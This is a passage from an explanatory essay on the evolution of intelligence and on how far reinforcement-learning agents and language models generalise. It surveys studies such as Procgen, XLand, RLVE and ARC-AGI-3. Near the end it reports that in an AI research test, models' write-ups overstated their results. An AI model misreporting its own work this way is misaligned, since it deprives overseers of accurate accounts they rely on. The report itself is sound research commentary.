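With *b* = 10 and *c* = 1, at least a tenth of the population must have the mutation before it helps. The first carrier in a group of 1,000 gains almost nothing and loses the full *c*. Selection would therefore tend to remove a mutation that would benefit everyone if it became common.

One possible solution is that animals spend much of their time with relatives. Each of a carrier's children has about a 50% chance of inheriting the mutation. If 40% of the carrier's exchanges are with its children, the average benefit is 0.4 × 0.5 × 10 = 2, which is more than the carrier loses. The mutation could then spread from family to family until it was common enough to help everyone.

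Understanding could also have come first. An animal that can tell from another's cry what kind of danger is near benefits even if the caller didn't mean to inform it. Barton and Barrett (2025), in *Embodied cognitive evolution and the limits of convergence*, mention monkeys that respond to different alarm calls with different kinds of escape. Once others listen, clearer calls can help the caller's relatives, which in turn makes better listening more useful. Each step is useful on its own, so the mutual dependence of calling and understanding doesn't rule out gradual evolution. But many species have alarm calls and only humans have grammar, so some later step may have been difficult.

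Culture has a similar problem. A talent for learning from others is of little use until others know something worth learning, and they can't build up much knowledge without that talent. González-Forero's model doesn't show how our ancestors got past this, because he himself changed the value for how useful learning is, and brains then grew in response.

### Crows, apes and octopuses

If reaching intelligence had taken a long run of luck, we would expect few other animals to have got far towards it. One way to check is to count how often animals invent things. In 1921, people in the English town of Swaythling saw blue tits opening milk bottles to drink the cream, and by 1949 observers had reported the trick from hundreds of places. *Brains, innovations, tools and cultural transmission* (Lefebvre, 2013) reviews collections of reports of animal inventions, including more than 2,300 from birds.

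Some species appear in far more of these reports than others, partly because scientists watch them more. After correcting for this, researchers still found that crows and ravens were more than eight standard deviations above the average for birds. Among primates, the great apes, capuchin monkeys, and baboons and macaques also had unusually high rates. Lefebvre concludes that a high rate of invention evolved separately three or four times in primates alone. Capuchins have been evolving separately from the other two groups for more than 40 million years.

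He also gives a reason to think that invention involves a fairly general ability. Selection can build a specialised skill when animals face the same problem repeatedly, as when birds that store food badly die each winter. But an invention, by definition, deals with something new, so it is less likely to come from a skill that selection built for that particular problem.

Barton and Barrett object to treating clever behaviour in animals as different as crows and octopuses as one ability that evolved several times. They point out that people tend to look for human talents, such as planning, and call a crow a feathered ape, but nobody asks whether humans are wingless crows or bony octopuses. A crow's problem-solving depends on its beak and eyes, and an octopus's on its arms, so similar results may come from very different mechanisms. Complicated behaviour can also have a simple cause. Leadbeater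 and Thornton describe an account in which gulls learn to open crisp bags without needing to plan, because the bag itself becomes rewarding after so often leading to food.

This is a serious objection to saying that crows and apes share a general intelligence. It has less bearing on whether useful steps towards flexible behaviour are common. If several very different bodies and brains can support invention, there may be many ways to reach it, just as many different mutations led to EQU.

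These animals also weaken the observer-selection argument somewhat, because our existence doesn't require them. Suppose that each of 1,000 separate lineages had a one in a million chance of becoming as inventive as crows. The chance that three or more would become so is about one in six billion. Finding several is therefore evidence that this level isn't that hard to reach.

The calculation treats the lineages as independent, which they aren't. Chimpanzees are weak evidence, because they share nearly all of our evolutionary history. Crows are better evidence, since their ancestors split from ours more than 300 million years ago, and octopuses are better still, since theirs split off more than 500 million years ago. But even octopuses may share with us the lucky early brain that Shulman suggested.

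Octopuses also show that an animal can become good at solving problems without large groups or long childhoods, which Ngo lists among the things that may have helped our ancestors. Most octopuses live alone, and many die soon after breeding, so the young can't learn from their parents. That may be one reason their abilities haven't developed further. Neither octopuses nor crows have developed grammar or science, so they are evidence only about the earlier part of the path to general intelligence. The later part has happened only once that we know of, in our own lineage, and we were certain to find it there because we couldn't have asked the question otherwise.

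## How far agents generalise from many simulated tasks

Sutskever and Amodei disagree about how far a network's abilities carry over to tasks it never trained on. The regression experiments can't settle this, because most of their new tasks were more regression problems. Simulated worlds allow harder tests, because researchers can train an agent there by RL, control how many tasks it practises, and choose how unfamiliar the test tasks are.

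A task can be new in different ways. Suppose a robot has learned to put cups on shelves and plates in drawers. Putting cups on shelves in another kitchen is a new instance of a known task. Putting cups in a drawer is a new combination of known parts. Washing the cups is a new kind of task. The boundaries are blurry, but a robot could shelve cups perfectly in the new kitchen and still be unable to start washing them.

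### Ten thousand levels of one game

In *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019) introduced Procgen, a set of 16 simple video games for which a program can generate almost unlimited levels. They trained agents on between 100 and 100,000 levels of a game, always for 200 million steps, and tested them on new levels of the same game. Agents trained on few levels nearly always did much better on those levels than on new ones. Agents needed as many as 10,000 training levels to close the gap.

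In many of the games, adding levels past a certain number also raised the score on the training levels. Cobbe and colleagues think a large set of levels works as a built-in curriculum.

The researchers also trained agents on levels in a fixed order, as in many old video games. An agent began at the first level each time and moved on only when it finished the level it was on. Most agents became competent at the first several levels. When the researchers shuffled the order, they found that the agents had learned almost nothing about playing the game in general.

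In the Procgen experiment, larger networks learned faster and did better on new levels. This supports the scaling hypothesis, although in the regression experiments a deeper network needed more tasks before it stopped memorising. Each Procgen agent played only one game, so the experiment shows generalisation only to new levels of the same game.

### Hide-and-seek

Agents can also create variety for each other. *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) describes an OpenAI experiment in which teams of agents played hide-and-seek among movable boxes and ramps. The hiders scored when no seeker could see any of them, the seekers scored otherwise, and neither team received a reward for using the objects.

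At first the hiders just ran away and the seekers chased them. After about 25 million games, the hiders learned to build shelters from boxes. After another 75 million, the seekers learned to climb in with ramps, and after 10 million more, the hiders learned to lock the ramps away at the edge of the play area. By 380 million games, the seekers had found a quirk in the simulated physics that let them stand on a box and ride it to the shelter. The hiders then learned to lock up every box before they built anything.

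Each strategy gave the other team a harder problem, much as cleverer rivals do in the social account of human brain growth. So competition can lead agents through a long series of rewarded steps that nobody planned. Variety still mattered, because agents went through fewer stages when the researchers randomised the surroundings less.

The researchers then trained the agents further on tests of abilities such as navigation, construction and remembering that hidden objects still exist. On several tests, the hide-and-seek agents learned faster or ended up better than agents trained from scratch, but Baker and colleagues say the differences were "not drastic". Hundreds of millions of games of hide-and-seek had helped only modestly with these tests, which were closer to new kinds of task. The researchers suspect that the agents' skills were too entangled for further training to reuse them easily.

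### XLand: many games in one world

DeepMind tried a much wider range of games in *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021). In a simulated world called XLand, a program creates games by combining landscapes, objects, other players and goals. A goal might be to hold a purple sphere, or to stand near a yellow one while watching an opponent. The final agent trained on about 700,000 games.

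The agent scored in every held-out test task that a person could have solved, though a single moment of success counted as scoring. It also averaged at least 65% of the maximum score on 42 hand-designed tasks that it had never trained on, including versions of capture the flag, hide-and-seek and king of the hill.

In one task, the agent had to reach an object on a ledge with no ramp, although every high place in its training worlds had been accessible. It threw objects around until a slab landed against the ledge, then froze the slab in place with a gadget and walked up it. Stooke and colleagues acknowledge that it may have been moving things around because it didn't know what to do, but that habit is useful in many unfamiliar situations.

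The agent's failures show more clearly where its abilities ended:

- It had to build a ramp across a chasm to reach an object. It fell in and couldn't get out. Its training worlds contained no traps like this, and it behaved as if it could never get stuck.
- It could build one ramp, but failed at tasks that needed several.
- It had to bring another player to a particular floor. That player was programmed to follow it, so it only had to walk there, but it never experimented enough to find this out.

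Capture the flag combined skills the agent already had, such as finding and carrying objects. The chasm task required caution that no training game had rewarded, and the third task required the agent to discover that it could lead another player around. The agent generalised well to new combinations of familiar skills, but much less well to tasks that depended on behaviour that had never been useful in training.

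It could still learn some of these things quickly. After about 30 more minutes of training on individual hand-designed tasks, its average score on a selection of them rose from 39% to 77% of the maximum. Agents trained on those tasks from scratch for the same time reached 9%. The extra training also taught it an easier version of the task with the follower.

Most random XLand tasks were too easy or too hard to teach the agent anything, so a program selected tasks that the agent had not yet mastered but did better on than random movement would. Without this selection, scores near the weak end of the agents' range fell by about 65%. This is good evidence for Clune's view that a program should search for useful tasks, because a vast range of tasks was not enough without a way to choose among them.

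### AdA: working out hidden rules

DeepMind's next agent, AdA, had to deal with unfamiliar rules. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) describes an expanded XLand with more than 10^40 possible tasks. The researchers sampled a large pool of these before training, and that pool is probably what Hughes and colleagues meant by 25 billion task variants.

A rule might be that when a yellow sphere comes near a black cube, both disappear and a purple cube appears. The researchers could hide some or all of a rule, so AdA had to experiment. It got several attempts at each task and remembered earlier ones, but its weights didn't change during testing. On new tasks that people had designed, it improved about as fast as trained human players.

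AdA needed a suitable memory to do this. Versions with an ordinary recurrent network, the family that includes the LSTM, couldn't adapt. Versions that could look back at stored memories did much better, and a transformer did best. Kirsch and colleagues had found a similar difference with scrambled digits. So the learning method mattered even with an enormous range of tasks.

Under Zhang and colleagues' definition, AdA adapted to new environments, since the rules changed what its actions did. But those rules always combined a fixed set of objects and conditions. It is impressive that AdA generalised to new combinations in a world of coloured shapes, but this doesn't show how well it would perform in a world made of different parts.

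### When more variety stops helping

Sutton wants systems whose weights keep changing as they meet new tasks. In *Task diversity produces systematic transfer but inhibits continual reinforcement learning*, Seth, Shah and colleagues (2026) tested how the variety of training tasks affects this kind of learning. They used a simulated world called Banyan, where an agent moves around a small grid and combines coloured shapes to make a goal object. It can see the goal but not the recipe, and some wrong combinations end the attempt immediately.

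The researchers could vary the layout of the walls, the objects in a recipe, and the recipe's structure (which steps depend on which). Changing the layout or the objects gives a new instance of a known task, while changing the structure is closer to a new combination of known parts.

They first trained agents on one set of tasks and then moved them to a second set, with 100 million steps on each. If *S* is the share of attempts that succeed, the change in success at the switch is

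$$\Delta = S_{\text{start of second set}} - S_{\text{end of first set}}$$

The first set had between 1 and 10,000 layouts or choices of objects, or between 1 and 256 structures. As each kind of variety increased, Δ got closer to zero, meaning the agents' performance dropped less when the tasks changed. This happened with two quite different RL algorithms. With variety in structure, but not in layouts or objects, agents also did better on the first set after training on the second.

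Variety didn't always remove the drop. In another simulated world, where the agent moved objects by bumping into them, raising the number of object choices from 1 to 1,000 only reduced the drop from about 0.95 to 0.5.

The researchers then trained agents on ten sets in a row. No two sets shared a layout, a full recipe structure or a combination of ingredients, though individual objects could reappear. Each set had equal numbers of full-length recipes and layouts, and any recipe could appear in any layout.

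| Recipes in each set (and layouts) | Possible combinations | Success at the end of the tenth set |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 256 | 0.94 |
| 32 | 1,024 | 0.89 |
| 64 | 4,096 | 0.87 |
| 128 | 16,384 | 0.83 |
| 256 | 65,536 | 0.81 |

With 16 recipes and layouts, agents' success rate rose from set to set, from about 0.69 at the end of the first to 0.94 at the end of the tenth. With 256, agents lost almost nothing at each switch to a new set but also gained very little, going from about 0.79 at the end of the third set to 0.81 at the end of the tenth. Their success on the first set rose from about 0.77 to 0.93 without further practice on it.

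Every agent trained for the same number of steps, regardless of task variety. Agents at the highest variety had 256 times as many combinations to practise as those with 16 recipes and layouts, so they got far less practice at each. This may account for part of the difference in the table, but it can't explain why the agents ended up better at the first set than at the tenth, since they had trained equally long on both and had practised the tenth more recently.

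Seth and colleagues' explanation is that later training kept improving what the agents knew about all the sets, but made them learn less about what was specific to the newest one. They suggest that what an agent learns early shapes how it learns afterwards, but they haven't tested this.

The researchers tried several remedies, one at a time. Using larger networks, replacing the recurrent network with a transformer, and adding extra practice on earlier sets didn't help. Giving the network a separate output layer for each set didn't help either, and it removed the improvement on the first set. Continual backpropagation, which Sutton helped to develop, also failed. It keeps replacing the network's least useful units with new random ones, much like the scheme he described in his Sequoia interview, so its failure is a setback for that part of his proposal. The researchers didn't test his idea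 of learning a separate step size for every weight.

The same pattern appeared in Kinetix, a simulated world of randomly generated physics puzzles. The agent controls motors and thrusters to make a green object touch a blue one without touching a red one. Success rates were lower than in Banyan, but agents again kept improving at moderate variety and levelled off at the highest.

These results partly support Amodei, because broadly trained agents performed almost as well at the start of new combinations as they had at the end of old ones. They are less encouraging about whether a broadly trained system will keep learning on the job by changing its weights. However, the networks were tiny compared with modern language models, and Seth and colleagues accept that much larger networks may behave differently.

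### Two hundred tasks and a head start

Banyan's tasks all take place in one simple world. In *Learning Massively Multitask World Models for Continuous Control*, Hansen, Su and Wang (2025) trained a single agent, Newt, on 200 tasks from ten very different collections. Newt had to control walking robots and robot arms, collect coins with a small rocket and play Atari games. Each task came with a written instruction and between 10 and 40 demonstrations. Newt first learned from the demonstrations and then practised all 200 tasks with RL.

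Newt averaged 0.192 on 20 unseen tasks, some of which involved unfamiliar robot bodies, before any practice on them. An untrained agent averaged 0.013. After 100,000 steps of practice on each task, Newt scored 0.868 and an agent that had started from scratch scored 0.480.

Newt's broad training mostly gave it a head start in learning new tasks. That is closer to Chollet's idea of intelligence than a high score on the 200 tasks it trained on would be. But Chollet would also count those 200 tasks as experience that the other agent lacked, so the comparison doesn't show that Newt learns more efficiently overall.

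Language was one obstacle. In six pushing tasks, Newt succeeded 0.3% of the time when the instruction named an object it hadn't read about in training. Replacing that word with the familiar but incorrect "cube" raised its success rate to 21%. The same change lowered its success at picking up and placing objects from 10.5% to zero. Newt had seen only one fixed instruction for each task, so it had little chance to learn what individual words meant.

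Even on its training tasks, Newt did poorly in some collections, including Atari, and often did no better than an agent that only imitated the demonstrations. Hansen and colleagues suggest that this is because many Atari games have little in common except the controls. If so, adding more games may not help much, because an agent can carry little over from one to another.

### From spatulas to knives

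Robots that have already had broad training can benefit from RL on far fewer tasks. In *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement*, Korniak, Bagatella and colleagues (2026) started with π0.5, a model that controls a robot from camera images and written commands. Before RL, it could pick up household objects in simulated homes about 30% of the time. They then trained it with RL on between 1 and 144 tasks, each with a particular object in a particular scene.

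Training on one task often made the robot worse at picking up unfamiliar objects. With more tasks and the right method, its success rate rose by up to 58 percentage points with familiar objects in new scenes, and by up to 39 points with new objects.

After training with more objects, the robot did better than it had at the start on both new objects and new scenes. Training with one object in up to 16 scenes helped with new scenes but hardly at all with new objects, which may need a different grip, while a new scene mostly just looks different.

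The gains also depended on how closely the practice objects resembled the test objects. Practice with spatulas helped the robot pick up knives, which need a similar grip. Success with forks and knives stopped rising after 64 tasks, perhaps because none of the objects added later were much like them. This looks like fairly near transfer. Every test still involved picking something up, so the results cover only new instances and, at most, new versions of a familiar skill.

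The learning method mattered as well. The simplest one trained the robot to imitate its own successful attempts. With 64 training tasks, this made it about 11 points worse at picking up new objects than before. The more successful methods trained a critic, a network that estimates how promising each possible action is. One of them left the robot's original model unchanged and used the critic to choose the best of 32 generated actions, which still helped with new objects.

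A critic is a kind of value function, and Sutskever expected value functions only to make RL faster. In this experiment, the critic also affected how far the robot's training carried over. That is good evidence that the learning method can matter even when the tasks stay the same.

Korniak and colleagues also tried LIBERO, a collection of simulated robot tasks that differ much more from one another. Training on more of these tasks made the robot forget less of what it could already do, but didn't improve its performance on tasks it hadn't practised.

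## How far language models generalise from many tasks

The agents in XLand began with random weights, so they learned everything they could do from their training games. A language model begins RL after pretraining on a huge amount of text, which probably includes shopping advice, solved Sudoku puzzles and recipes for crafting tools in Minecraft. It can often do a task fairly well before RL on that task begins.

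This makes it hard to tell what caused an improvement. Suppose a model practises answering questions with a search engine and then gets better at online shopping. Its scores would look the same whether the practice taught it something new about searching or pretraining had already taught it how to search and the rewards only made it do so reliably.

Researchers can partly separate these explanations by training copies of one pretrained model on different tasks. The copies start out identical, so a consistent difference between them must come from the tasks. But this doesn't show how the tasks would affect a model with weaker pretraining, which might learn nothing from them because RL needs an occasional success to reward.

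### Practising in one environment

Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, trained the 3-billion-weight and 7-billion-weight versions of the language model Qwen2.5. They used five environments. In WebShop, the model has to buy a product that fits a description. In SearchQA, it answers questions using a search engine. In TextCraft, it crafts Minecraft items, and in ALFWorld, it does household chores. BabyAI is a simple grid world.

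The researchers split each environment's tasks into easy and hard ones, based on how well the larger model did before RL. Training it on only the easy WebShop tasks raised its score on the hard ones from 17 to 78 out of 100, nearly as much as training on the hard ones, which raised it to 81. In SearchQA, training on the easy questions raised the score on hard questions from 10 to 21, and training on the hard ones raised it to 27.

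Training on the easy tasks before the hard ones gave the best overall score in five of the ten combinations of model and environment. This is some evidence for using a curriculum, but not enough to treat it as a reliable rule.

Xi and colleagues then trained the models in one environment and tested them in the other four. These are the larger model's scores:

| Trained in | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI |
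|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of them | 28.6 | 31.2 | 33.6 | 26.6 | 67.0 |
| WebShop | 86.5 | 33.3 | 40.8 | 24.1 | 79.2 |
| SearchQA | 47.1 | 46.1 | 35.3 | 16.8 | 80.3 |
| TextCraft | 38.3 | 32.2 | 80.9 | 31.5 | 78.0 |
| ALFWorld | 34.3 | 29.6 | 36.1 | 92.0 | 72.9 |
| BabyAI | 10.3 | 29.4 | 39.3 | 28.1 | 88.8 |

On average, the model gained 41 points in the environment where it trained and 3.4 points in each of the others. The smaller model gained 51 and 3.3.

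The biggest transfer was from SearchQA to WebShop, which also involves searching. Before RL, the model tended to paste the whole product description into the search box. After practising with SearchQA, it searched for the important details. RL could easily have brought out something the model already knew, since its pretraining text must have contained plenty of sensible search queries.

Training in BabyAI made the model much worse at WebShop. BabyAI lists the available actions at every step and WebShop does not, and Xi and colleagues found that the model had come to depend on the list.

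The researchers also trained the larger model in two environments, one after the other. Training in WebShop alone raised its TextCraft score by 7 points, while training in WebShop and then a second environment raised it by 10 to 16 points in total. But the model scored only 23 on WebShop after training in TextCraft and then BabyAI, compared with 38 after training in TextCraft alone.

The order of training also mattered. A model that trained in BabyAI and then SearchQA scored 16 points higher on TextCraft than one that trained in them in the reverse order. Their training was equally broad, so breadth alone can't explain how well they generalised.

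Forgetting was less of a problem than Sutton's warnings might suggest. When the larger model was trained in WebShop and then in TextCraft, it lost only 0.2 points on WebShop. Training in all five environments one at a time worked about as well as mixing them.

### Four kinds of coding problem

In Sancaktar, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data*, the researchers changed the number of kinds of problem and kept the number of problems the same. They trained one copy of Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion weights, on 20,000 problems of a single kind, in which it had to write a program that turned given inputs into given outputs. They trained another copy on 5,000 of these and 5,000 of each of three other kinds:

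- predicting what a program will output
- finding an input that would produce a given output
- finding an input that makes a program fail a test.

The copy that practised all four kinds did better on mathematics, which neither copy had practised during RL. On new coding problems, it was slightly less likely to succeed on its first attempt but more likely to succeed at least once in ten attempts.

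The researchers also compared the four kinds with 25,000 real problems from programming contests. Models trained on the 20,000 synthetic problems again did better on mathematics, although they had fewer problems. Increasing the number of contest problems from 25,000 to 81,000 hadn't helped much, as Qwen3-8B still stopped improving early.

The comparison with contest problems is harder to interpret because the synthetic problems differed in more than variety. A larger model had also written them and adjusted their difficulty. The comparison between one kind of problem and four is better evidence that variety helped.

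Even so, this may not be far transfer. To predict a program's output without running it, a model has to work through the steps, much like doing a calculation. Perhaps variety helped only because one of the added kinds of task resembled mathematics. The researchers didn't train a copy of the model on each added kind separately, so we can't tell.

They also tested whether easier versions of hard problems help as steps towards solving them. They started with 1,012 hard problems and had a model write a medium and an easy version of each. One hard problem was to find the smallest angle that contains all the compass bearings leading out of each point on a map. Its easy version was just to find the angle between two bearings.

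Training on these chains made Qwen3-8B better at the medium and hard problems than training on unrelated problems of the same difficulty did. But it made little difference on separate tests of coding and mathematics. Rewarding small steps towards a skill can evidently teach that skill without improving general ability much.

### Four hundred puzzles

Four kinds of problem is still a very narrow range. In *RLVE*, Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) made 400 environments by hand. Each is a program that generates problems of one kind and checks the answers. The problems include sorting a list of numbers, filling in a Sudoku, and finding a route that visits every point in a network exactly once. The model can't run code, so it has to work out each answer in text.

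Every environment starts with easy problems. Once the model gets at least 90% of the hardest current problems right, the program adds a harder level. This keeps most problems at a difficulty the model can learn from through RL.

The researchers set aside 50 environments for testing and trained copies of four models on 1, 4, 16 or 256 of the others, keeping everything else the same. With each increase, all four models scored higher in the 50 unseen environments. Although a single environment can generate endless problems, training on more problems of the same kind did not work as well as training on more kinds.

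Next, they trained a model on all 400. It had only 1.5 billion weights, and its developers had already trained it with RL on about 136,000 problems until it almost stopped improving. RLVE raised its average score on six tests of mathematics, coding and logic by 3.37 points. Further training on the old problems raised it by only 0.49 points, even with more than three times as much computing power.

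RLVE is better evidence for breadth than the earlier two studies, because it increased the number of environments in several stages and the result was the same each time. But the test environments came from the same collection, and many of the 400 were adapted from programming contests, so an unseen puzzle may have closely resembled some used in training. The gain on outside tests was also modest.

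Adaptive difficulty mattered as well as breadth. The researchers also trained models on the same 256 environments with a fixed range of difficulty that included every level the adaptive version reached. These models did worse because many of the problems were too easy or too hard to teach them anything. DeepMind's researchers had found something similar in XLand.

Zeng and colleagues also tried having leading AI models write environments. The models often wrote ambiguous problems or unreliable checks, so the researchers decided that months of human work was worthwhile. This counts against Clune's hope that a program could generate the tasks, although newer models may write better ones.

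### Two hundred environments with pictures

In *Beyond Simply Environment Scaling* (August 2026), Zhu, Jin and colleagues found that adding environments could make a model worse. They collected 200 environments in which a model has to look at pictures, including Sudoku, the board game Othello, mazes with locked doors and a puzzle about sliding cars out of a traffic jam. Most of the experiments used Qwen3-VL-4B, a model with 4 billion weights that processes images and text.

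The researchers trained copies of the model on larger and larger sets of environments, but always on 7,680 problems in total. The scores went up and down as the sets grew.

Too little practice at each kind of task does not seem to fully explain the decline. The first experiment divided 7,680 problems among the environments, which gave 256 each with 30 environments but only about 45 with 170. Zhu and colleagues repeated it with 256 problems per environment, however many environments there were. Success in unseen environments still fell, from a peak of 36.4% with 60 training environments to 23.6% with 160. On 20 environments that were in every training set, success fell from a peak of 66.3% with 40 environments to 42.1% with 160.

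So the extra environments made the model worse at tasks it had practised just as much as before. This is negative transfer. To look for its cause, the researchers made two versions of each of six tasks, one that showed the task as a picture and one that described the same information in text. For each version, they trained six specialists on one task each and a single model on all six.

| Version | Average of the specialists | Model trained on all six | Relative loss |
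|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 70.4 | 69.5 | 1.3% |
| Pictures | 48.4 | 43.2 | 10.7% |

The tasks had the same rules in both versions, so the rules alone can't explain why mixing did more harm with pictures. The model trained on all six tasks was still better at every one of them than before RL, but it scored 59 on picture Sudoku, while the specialist scored 73.

Training on one task sometimes helped a lot with another. For example, a model trained to rotate a grid of numbers became just as good at reading a grid in a spiral as a model trained on spiral reading. This is near transfer, since both tasks require keeping track of positions in a grid.

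Tasks can interfere because gradient descent would change the weights in a different direction for each one. This direction is called the task's gradient, *g*. The cosine similarity of two gradients measures how well they agree:

$$\cos(g_i, g_j) = \frac{g_i \cdot g_j}{\lVert g_i \rVert\, \lVert g_j \rVert}$$

A value of 1 means the two tasks would change the weights in the same direction, and −1 means they would change them in opposite directions, so a small step that helps with one task makes the other worse. Zhu and colleagues found more strongly negative values with pictures than with text.

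### Choosing 30 out of 200

If some environments interfere with each other and others teach the same thing, a smaller set might work better. Zhu and colleagues had two models make a total of 40 attempts in each environment, then had GPT-5 break the attempts down into abilities, such as identifying the target's position. This gave 72 core abilities and a profile of which ones each environment exercised.

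A program then built up a training set one environment at a time. At each step it added the environment with the largest gain:

$$\text{gain} = \text{new abilities} - \text{redundancy} - \text{conflict}$$

"New abilities" is the total weight of the abilities the environment exercises that the set doesn't yet cover, with core abilities weighted more than minor ones. "Redundancy" is how closely the environment's profile matches that of the most similar environment already in the set. "Conflict" is how strongly the environment's gradient opposes that of any environment already in the set, and is zero if it opposes none.

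Suppose the set already contains Sudoku. A second number-filling puzzle would add few new abilities and overlap heavily with Sudoku, so its gain would be low. The sliding-car puzzle would add the ability to plan a series of moves, so its gain would be higher unless its gradient conflicted with Sudoku's.

The program covered all 72 abilities with 30 environments. The researchers compared this set with 30 environments drawn at random from a range of categories, and with the whole pool. They had set aside 30 other environments for testing, so the whole pool came to 170. These are the 4-billion-weight model's scores in the unseen environments:

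| Training set | Tasks with one answer | Tasks with a series of moves |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.8 | 9.5 |
| All 170 | 17.6 | 8.3 |
| Random 30 | 17.9 | 7.1 |
| Chosen 30 | 21.0 | 12.2 |
| Chosen 30, with support removed in stages | 22.1 | 16.8 |

Part of the chosen set's advantage came from more practice per environment. When the researchers trained the model on 256 problems from each of the 170 environments, it scored 20.5 on tasks with one answer, almost as high as with the chosen 30. But that took nearly six times as much training, and its score of 9.8 on tasks with a series of moves was still lower than with the chosen 30.

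When the program ignored conflict between environments, the score on tasks with a series of moves fell from 12.2 to 6.8, below the model's starting score. Zhu and colleagues also tried choosing 30 environments whose written descriptions differed as much as possible. This worked hardly better than choosing at random, probably because two tasks can look very different and still exercise the same abilities. Developers who add environments because they look varied may therefore be adding less breadth than they think.

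The chosen set also beat the random set for two models that weren't used to choose it: a larger version of Qwen3-VL, and InternVL3-8B, which is from a different family.

The last row of the table shows the effect of a curriculum. The researchers read 200 failed attempts and found that the model often misread the picture or didn't understand what its actions would do. They therefore began training with extra help in text: a description of the picture, the key facts about the current position, hints and the rules. They removed this help in stages until the model had only the picture and a short description of the task. The puzzles also got bigger within each stage. The curriculum helped most on tasks that required a series of moves.

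None of this improved the model's other abilities much. On three general tests of image understanding, the best training method raised the smaller model's scores by 0.4 to 1.2 points.

Zhu and colleagues' results fit Ngo's view that the choice of environments matters more than their number, while RLVE's results fit the view that more kinds of task are simply better. The two sets of results may be compatible, because RLVE's puzzles were all in text, where mixing tasks did little harm.

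Pretraining may explain the difference. Before RL, Qwen3-VL-4B averaged 47% on the text version of the six tasks but only 22% on the picture version. A model that already understands its input can work on the puzzle itself, while one that doesn't may have to learn a different way of interpreting the pictures for each environment, and these could interfere with one another. If so, better pretraining would reduce the need to choose environments carefully, roughly as the scaling hypothesis would predict.

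### ARC-AGI-3

All of these models are tiny compared with those leading companies sell. For the strongest models, outsiders can see only the scores.

The third version of Chollet's test, ARC-AGI-3, consists of small games without instructions. The player must work out what the actions do and what the goal is. The ARC Prize Foundation introduced it in March 2026 in *ARC-AGI-3*, which reported that people could solve every game and the best models scored under 1%. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3% on the standard test set-up, according to ARC Prize figures that Zvi quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 79%, as Zvi reported in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*.

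Some of the variation in such scores comes from the set-up, not the model. MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) describes an ARC test in which the official software deleted the model's private reasoning after every action and eventually removed its older actions too. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, scored 13.3%. When testers let it keep its reasoning and summarised old actions instead of deleting them, it scored 38.3% and wrote a sixth as much. GPT-6.2 Astra also scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3 with a set-up adapted for OpenAI's models.

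A player that forgets what it has tried will struggle to work out a game's rules. DeepMind's agent AdA also needed a suitable memory before it could adapt to hidden rules. But memory doesn't explain the whole rise in scores, because the 70.3% and 79% came from the standard set-up.

Supporters of scaling can take the rise from under 1% to 79% in eight months as strong evidence for their view, because it required no new theory of intelligence. Companies kept training large models on a widening range of tasks, as Amodei had forecast, and the models learned to play games that earlier models had failed at.

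Someone who holds the hard paths hypothesis would ask whether the models had trained on similar games. ARC makes some of its tasks public, and a company could write thousands more like them. Sutskever complained that developers take inspiration from tests in much this way. If that happened here, the scores would show that training on games of this kind makes a model good at new ones. That would be an achievement, since the rules differ from game to game, but it wouldn't show that the model had become better at law or biology.

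Outsiders don't know how much similar practice either model had, because companies keep most of their RL environments secret. The small studies suggest such practice could matter a great deal. RLVE improved models' scores on unseen puzzles by training them on other puzzles, and Xi and colleagues' models gained about twelve times as much where they trained as elsewhere.

How a model reaches a score also still matters. A person can attempt an ARC game after perhaps a few hundred hours of playing video games. A model that needed the equivalent of thousands of years of practice to reach the same score would be a less efficient learner, and so less intelligent by Chollet's definition.

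### Inventing a training method

Research is a harder test of generality, because a researcher has to find something that is not in the training data. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), from the research group Epoch AI, reported a test of whether AI models could invent a new way to train AI models. The test compared their inventions with a method people had recently published, which the models had never seen. In that method, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes.

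The models could run experiments worth thousands of dollars. GPT-5.6 Sol's best invention achieved 15% of the human method's improvement, and Claude Fable 5's achieved 2%. Both models' write-ups overstated their results. Epoch also tested two newer models, which did better but still didn't fully solve the task. Those two had already been exposed to the human method, so their results are weaker evidence of invention.

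*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, from AI as Normal Technology, describes a separate test with similar results. Researchers gave AI agents the main questions from two unpublished papers, along with six days and thousands of dollars' worth of resources. The papers' authors rejected both attempts. The agents proposed some impressive ideas but abandoned their most ambitious ones within a day on the basis of poor data. They stopped with more than half their budget for AI services unspent. When they reviewed their own work and found problems, they added caveats instead of trying something else.

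The authors knew they were judging an AI's work and may have preferred their own approach, so their rejections could be slightly harsh. But the agents' habits are visible in the logs, whatever the authors thought of the papers.

These failures are surprising given Zvi's report that Claude helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis that November. Each of the three views offers an explanation for them. On the scaling view, judging which ideas are worth pursuing is one of the last abilities to appear, and larger models will have it. This explanation could well be right, since the newest models had already improved on several research tasks by the autumn.

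On the hard paths view, the difference comes from what developers can reward. A computer can check every step of a proof, so a model can practise mathematics millions of times. But no program can reliably tell a promising research direction from a dull one, and finding out can take months. A model might therefore become very good at proofs without learning to judge research directions.

Those who blame the learning method would point out that the agents didn't learn much from their own experiments. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that models also struggled to improve over repeated attempts at a complicated board game. A good researcher gets better at a project over six days because each failure changes what they try next.

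According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the estimated success rate of agents in the company's own research rose from 13% in March to 35% in October on tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. But the rate depended heavily on the kind of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% of those that involved launching one, and 25% of those that involved writing the software that runs finished models.

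These figures show that an agent's success at one part of a job doesn't reliably predict its success at the rest. They don't prove that the agents have a collection of narrow skills, because some kinds of work may be harder than others.

### Do good models do everything well?

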